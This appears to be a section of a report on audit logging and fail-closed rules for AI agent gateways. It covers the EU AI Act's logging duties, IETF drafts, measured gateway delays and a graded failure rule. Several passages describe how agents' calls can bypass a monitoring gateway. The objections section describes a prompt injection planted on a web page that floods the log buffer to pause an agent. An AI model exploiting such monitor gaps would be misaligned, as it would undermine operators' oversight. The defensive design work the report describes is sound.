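### The EU AI Act and the logging standards

The EU AI Act deals with logging in Article 12, under which a high-risk system must be technically capable of keeping an automatic log for its whole lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, from 2 December 2027, and to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU set these dates in July 2026, when it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Many agents will fall outside Article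 12, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to.

Article 12 requires a capability, in wording that resembles the Orange Book's requirement that a C2 system "be able to" keep an audit trail. A company could argue that an agent complies if it can record its actions but drops some records when its disk is full. A regulator could answer that a system that regularly loses records does not allow recording throughout its lifetime. On either reading, Article 12 does not specify whether the agent should stop when it cannot write a record.

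Technical standards may fill this gap. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The copy of ISO's project page that Zhao cites, from 12 September, showed no published standard. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September. Zhao could not obtain either text. Because both standards are about logging, they may well include a rule for failed writes, so it is too early to conclude that the standards bodies have left the matter open.

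### The IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is also considering how to identify and audit agents. Its drafts are works in progress and create no legal duties.

One of them, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), covers how an agent proves its identity and gets permission to act. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) set out how to apply existing standards to agents. An IETF working group adopted that draft and replaced it with AIMS in September 2026. According to Zhao, AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven fields that each record must contain. The fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum and still not show where a document went. OWASP, which publishes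 security guidance for software developers, asks them to log those details.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes an addition to the earlier version of AIMS that pairs two records for each action, one for the request the system authorised and one for the request it sent. An investigator could compare them to see whether the agent sent what it had permission to send. If the second record is missing, the first still serves as an intent record, provided the system stored it before sending the request.

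Another individual draft submitted to the IETF, on evidence of what agents have done, comes closer to the problem of lost records. It says that the evidence must be complete, with "omissions detectable", to satisfy regulators, courts and insurers. It also says that people should be able to check the evidence without the operator's cooperation. Making omissions detectable would prevent silent drops, but a system could still detect an omission and let the action go ahead.

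Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, agree with Zhao that the agent should not be the only one to record its actions. In their design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each produce records, and a shared identifier links them. If an agent books the wrong flight, an investigator could use these records to work out whether the user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's was at fault. The records go to a store separate from the agent, although the draft also lets an agent's operator run its own store if others are willing to trust it.

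The draft has no rule for an action whose record cannot be stored. It is meant to let auditors establish afterwards what happened, and does not cover using records to control agents in real time. Under the draft, important records should also go into a public or shared log that nobody can rewrite without being detected. An agent's operator should register the records there before they leave the system that produced them, "or as soon as network conditions permit".

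That exception allows the action to come first. Suppose an agent makes a payment while the shared log is unreachable. The record can stay on the agent's machine until the connection returns, but if the disk fails before then, the agent's record of the payment is lost. The bank's own record may still show the payment, but only if the bank kept one. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design does not handle a dishonest service that refuses to record what happened.

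## Choosing a failure rule for agent actions

When the audit log fails, a graded rule lets an agent keep reading data for a while but blocks any irreversible action. Refusing every unrecorded action would stop the agent from checking a shop's stock because a disk is full, while always dropping records would let it make a payment that nobody can trace.

Such a rule needs a gateway, a component outside the agent that receives its tool calls and can record or refuse them. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents instead keep a simple log file. They recommend letting only the runtime write to the log and using storage that makes any change to old entries detectable.

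### How agents differ from operating systems

Halting a server interrupts everyone who uses it, but a gateway can stop one agent and leave the machine and the other agents running. Stopping only the agent helps less when people depend on it. Suppose an agent restarts any server that crashes in a hospital's patient-record system. If the gateway pauses the agent, the servers keep running, but the next one to crash stays down until a person notices.

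The hospital should therefore decide in advance which actions the agent may take without the main log. It could let the agent restart a server, with the record going to a small separate store, but should not let it delete patients' records. The gateway should also alert the person on duty whenever it pauses the agent, because a person can restart a server by hand.

Tool calls are also much rarer than system calls. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents. The agents averaged 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes per developer request, or about one call every 24 seconds. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, averages 45.6 per session. By comparison, programs in Sekar and colleagues' most intense test made about 17 million system calls a second. A gateway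 can therefore wait for each record to reach the disk, which would be far too slow for a kernel that records every call.

Even a few calls can have many effects. Shell commands and similar operations made up 37.4% of the calls in *AgentLogs*, and one command can start a script that sends a thousand emails. The gateway would record only one call, so an investigator who wanted to know who received the emails would need another record, such as the mail server's.

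Many of an agent's actions also have effects outside the machine that no backup can undo. Ordinary programs send emails and make payments too, but the kernel can detect only data leaving over a network connection. A gateway can identify which tool the agent is trying to use and for what, so it can treat a payment differently from a stock check.

Only a small share of calls may need the strict treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's Claude models appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting them. Some of the actions may also have been simulations.

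The failure rule is harder to choose when an agent is halfway through a payment. Suppose one call reserves $500 on a customer's card and a second call collects it. If the log fails between the two, refusing the second call ties up the customer's money and leaves the shop unpaid. To avoid this, the gateway can store an intent record for the whole payment before the first call and set aside space for the outcome record. If the log then fails, the agent can finish or cancel that payment but can't start another.

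If the connection breaks during the second call, the agent may be unable to tell whether the shop has been paid. It should use the identifier in the intent record to check with the payment service. Retrying without checking might charge the customer twice.

*MemTX* (2026), a design for agents' memory, has a similar rule for refunds. It blocks a refund until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible, but it doesn't block reversible tools. A blocked call returns a reason, so the agent can fix the problem and try again. A gateway with a failed log could likewise tell the agent that the payment is on hold and when to retry.

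### What it costs to check each call

Checking and recording tool calls before they run added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, according to Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*. The measurement comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested their own gateway, also called AEGIS, which handles a tool call like this:

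1. Code inside the agent's program intercepts the call and sends it to the gateway, and the agent waits.
2. The gateway extracts all the text in the call, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as attempts to read password files.
4. It checks the call against the operator's policies.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

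AEGIS signs a record of each decision and links it to the previous record in a hash chain. While a person reviews a call, the agent can't run other tools or query the model. So AEGIS can already pause a single agent, although it does so because a call looks risky.

Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation and report that 95% took less than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% less than 23.1. Their chart gives slightly different figures, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds. Either way, the delay is tiny compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply. For an average request in Zhu and colleagues' data, which takes 4.3 minutes, it would add less than a tenth of a second.

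The test is less informative about how much delay a strict failure rule would add. The researchers list text extraction, the round trip to the gateway, call classification and policy checks as the timed steps. They don't list writing the audit record, so a gateway that waits for the record to reach the disk before it allows a call could take longer. A gateway on another machine would also add network delay.

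Nobody else appears to have repeated the measurement. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a deployed agent. They summarize AEGIS as having no built-in way to recover from missing logs and depending on outside evidence.

Measurements from other systems also suggest that recording adds little delay. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for a recorder that protects its log against tampering. In *Hearsay* (2026), a recording proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds over 300 calls. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports less than a millisecond for checking a call to a local tool, but that system writes its audit log in the background, so a call may run before its record is safe.

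A slow disk would barely slow a typical coding agent. If the gateway had to wait 50 milliseconds for each record, an agent that makes a call every 24 seconds would lose about 0.2% of its time.

### A gateway that denies unrecorded calls

AegisAgent, a separate project despite its name, has an explicit rule for audit failures. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes two cases:

- If the queue of events for security monitoring is full, the gateway denies any call that is high-risk or would change something. It still considers low-risk reads.
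- If the gateway can't write its decision to the database, it returns an error, which the agent's software treats as a denial. This stops reads too. The gateway also reports itself as unhealthy, so that new calls go to another copy of it.

The first case is close to a graded rule, while the second amounts to refusing everything. The guide isn't entirely consistent. Its closing advice allows low-risk reads to continue when the database is unavailable, but its table denies them.

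AegisAgent shows that a developer can write such a rule, but not that the rule works. According to the guide, a test backs up every row of its table. Some of the tests it names check that the agent's software denies a call when the gateway returns an error, but judging by their names and descriptions, none fills the event queue or makes an audit write fail. An operator should do both on a test system before relying on the rule.

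*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for another gateway, describes a more demanding test. Its developers plan to restart the gateway and cut off its decision service while an agent is working. They will then compare the calls that reached outside services with the log, and treat any missing record as a defect. The test is still only planned, so there are no results yet to show how often such gateways lose records.

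### The graded rule

| Action | While the log works | While the log is down |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, such as a payment or an external email | Store an intent record, then act | Refuse |
| Reversible change, such as an edit to a file with a saved earlier version | Store an intent record, then act | Refuse, unless another system records the change |
| Harmless read, such as a stock check | Record it | Keep the record in a memory buffer, and pause the agent when the buffer is full |

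This grading follows from the break-even rule for stopping a machine. Delaying a payment by a minute or two usually does little harm, while having no record of a fraudulent one could do a lot. A missing record of a stock check does so little harm that even a short interruption may do more.

When the log works again, the gateway writes the buffered records with their original times. It also logs when the failure began and ended, how many calls it refused and how long it paused the agent. A crash during the outage would destroy the buffer, so the gateway should immediately report the failure to another machine.

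Sorting actions into these groups is probably the hardest part. A shell command can list files or delete them, so the tool's name is not enough to classify a call. AEGIS gives more weight to a call's content than to the tool's name, but even the full command may not show what a script will do. If the gateway can't classify an action, the safe choice is to treat it as irreversible. For a coding agent, that could mean refusing a large share of its calls during an outage. Developers can reduce the number of refusals by running commands on a disposable copy of the files with no network access, so that nothing a command does there is permanent.

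Some reads can also cause harm. Retrieving patients' medical records was among the riskier kinds of tool use that Anthropic found, and a request to a website can leak a secret in the URL. Nobody can take back a disclosure, so both belong with the irreversible actions.

Suppose the log is down for 90 seconds while an agent attempts 4 actions a second. Five percent of the actions are irreversible, and the rest are harmless reads. The buffer holds 300 records.

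- The agent makes 3.8 reads a second, so the buffer fills after 300 / 3.8, or about 79 seconds.
- By then the gateway has refused about 16 irreversible actions (0.2 × 79).
- It pauses the agent for the remaining 11 seconds, in which the agent would have attempted about 44 more actions.

If the gateway dropped records instead, all 360 actions would go ahead unrecorded, including 18 irreversible ones. If it refused everything, the agent would get nothing done for 90 seconds. Under the graded rule, the worst outcome for the log is a crash just before logging recovers, which would destroy the records of 300 harmless reads, but no payment or email would lack an intent record.

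The number of refusals before the pause doesn't depend on how fast the agent works, though a faster agent fills the buffer sooner. With a buffer of *B* records and an irreversible share *s*, the number is *B* × *s* / (1 − *s*), or 300 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 16. This assumes the agent moves on to other work after a refusal. If it kept retrying the same payment, the gateway would count each attempt.

The operator should size the buffer by deciding how many records of reads it is acceptable to lose in a crash. Memory is hardly a limit, since 300 records take up about 150 kilobytes at 512 bytes each, the size that Bindschaedler and colleagues report per event.

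Most agents would notice the rule much less than the one in the example:

| Case | Actions a second | Irreversible share | Time until the buffer fills | Irreversible actions refused in a 90-second outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 4 | 5% | 79 seconds | About 16 |
| The same speed, with Anthropic's irreversible share | 4 | 0.8% | 76 seconds | 2 or 3 |
| One coding agent at Zhu and colleagues' average speed | 0.04 | 0.8% | About 2 hours | Usually none (about 1 in every 33 outages) |

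At that average speed, about 95 coding agents would produce 4 actions a second. The average doesn't show busy periods, though. In Zhu and colleagues' data, half of all requests needed no more than two tool calls, but the busiest 1% needed at least 113. The last row is also only a rough guide, because it combines figures from two groups of users.

### Objections

An agent's own activity can trigger the pause. An attacker could plant an instruction on a web page that makes the agent read thousands of files. The resulting records would fill the buffer if the log is down, and might fill the log's disk if the log is working. The gateway can limit the damage by giving each agent its own buffer and share of the disk, so that a flood of records pauses only the agent that produced it. Per-thread recording similarly makes a busy program wait only for its own records. The flood can't hide a payment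 either, because the gateway still refuses any irreversible action it can't record.

A rate limit also helps. AEGIS allows each agent 100 requests a minute, so an agent could make at most 200 in a 90-second outage and could not fill a buffer of 300. But the same limit would restrict the agent in the example, which attempts 240 actions a minute, even when the log was working. Neither measure protects an agent that people depend on, such as the one in the hospital, because an attacker may want to pause that agent. It still needs its list of permitted actions and a person on duty.

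Operators may also switch the rule off, as many avoided the halt on servers. Nobody seems to have studied this for audit failures, but there is evidence about a related safeguard. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users must approve each action by default. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have given up the safeguard that needed their constant attention but still stepped in when something went wrong.

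A failure rule does not affect users while the log works, so they have less reason to turn it off. False alarms from the same gateway could be a bigger problem. In Yuan and colleagues' test, AEGIS wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If such errors were spread evenly, a request with 10.8 tool calls would have about a 12% chance of at least one (1 − 0.988^10.8). An operator tired of false alarms might remove the whole gateway, including its recorder. It is therefore safer to let operators adjust the attack filter without changing the failure rule. Turning off the rule should require a second person, expire after a set time and leave a record on another machine.

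The hardest objection to answer is that a gateway can monitor only what passes through it. AEGIS does not protect against calls that an agent makes outside the monitored software, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

The operator can close some of the routes around the gateway. If only the gateway holds the password for the payment service, the service will reject any payment the agent tries to make directly. Network rules can stop the agent from reaching any mail server except through the gateway.

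*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in where to put the gateway. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check at the payment service is hard to bypass, but the information available there may show only whose password the agent used, not who asked for the payment or why. The paper recommends combining checks at several points, including limits that the operating system places on files and network connections.

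Shell commands remain a weak point even then. The operator needs the operating system's own audit trail to find out what the resulting program did, and that trail may have lost records too. The bank's list of payments can reveal a payment that both logs missed, but only after it has gone through.
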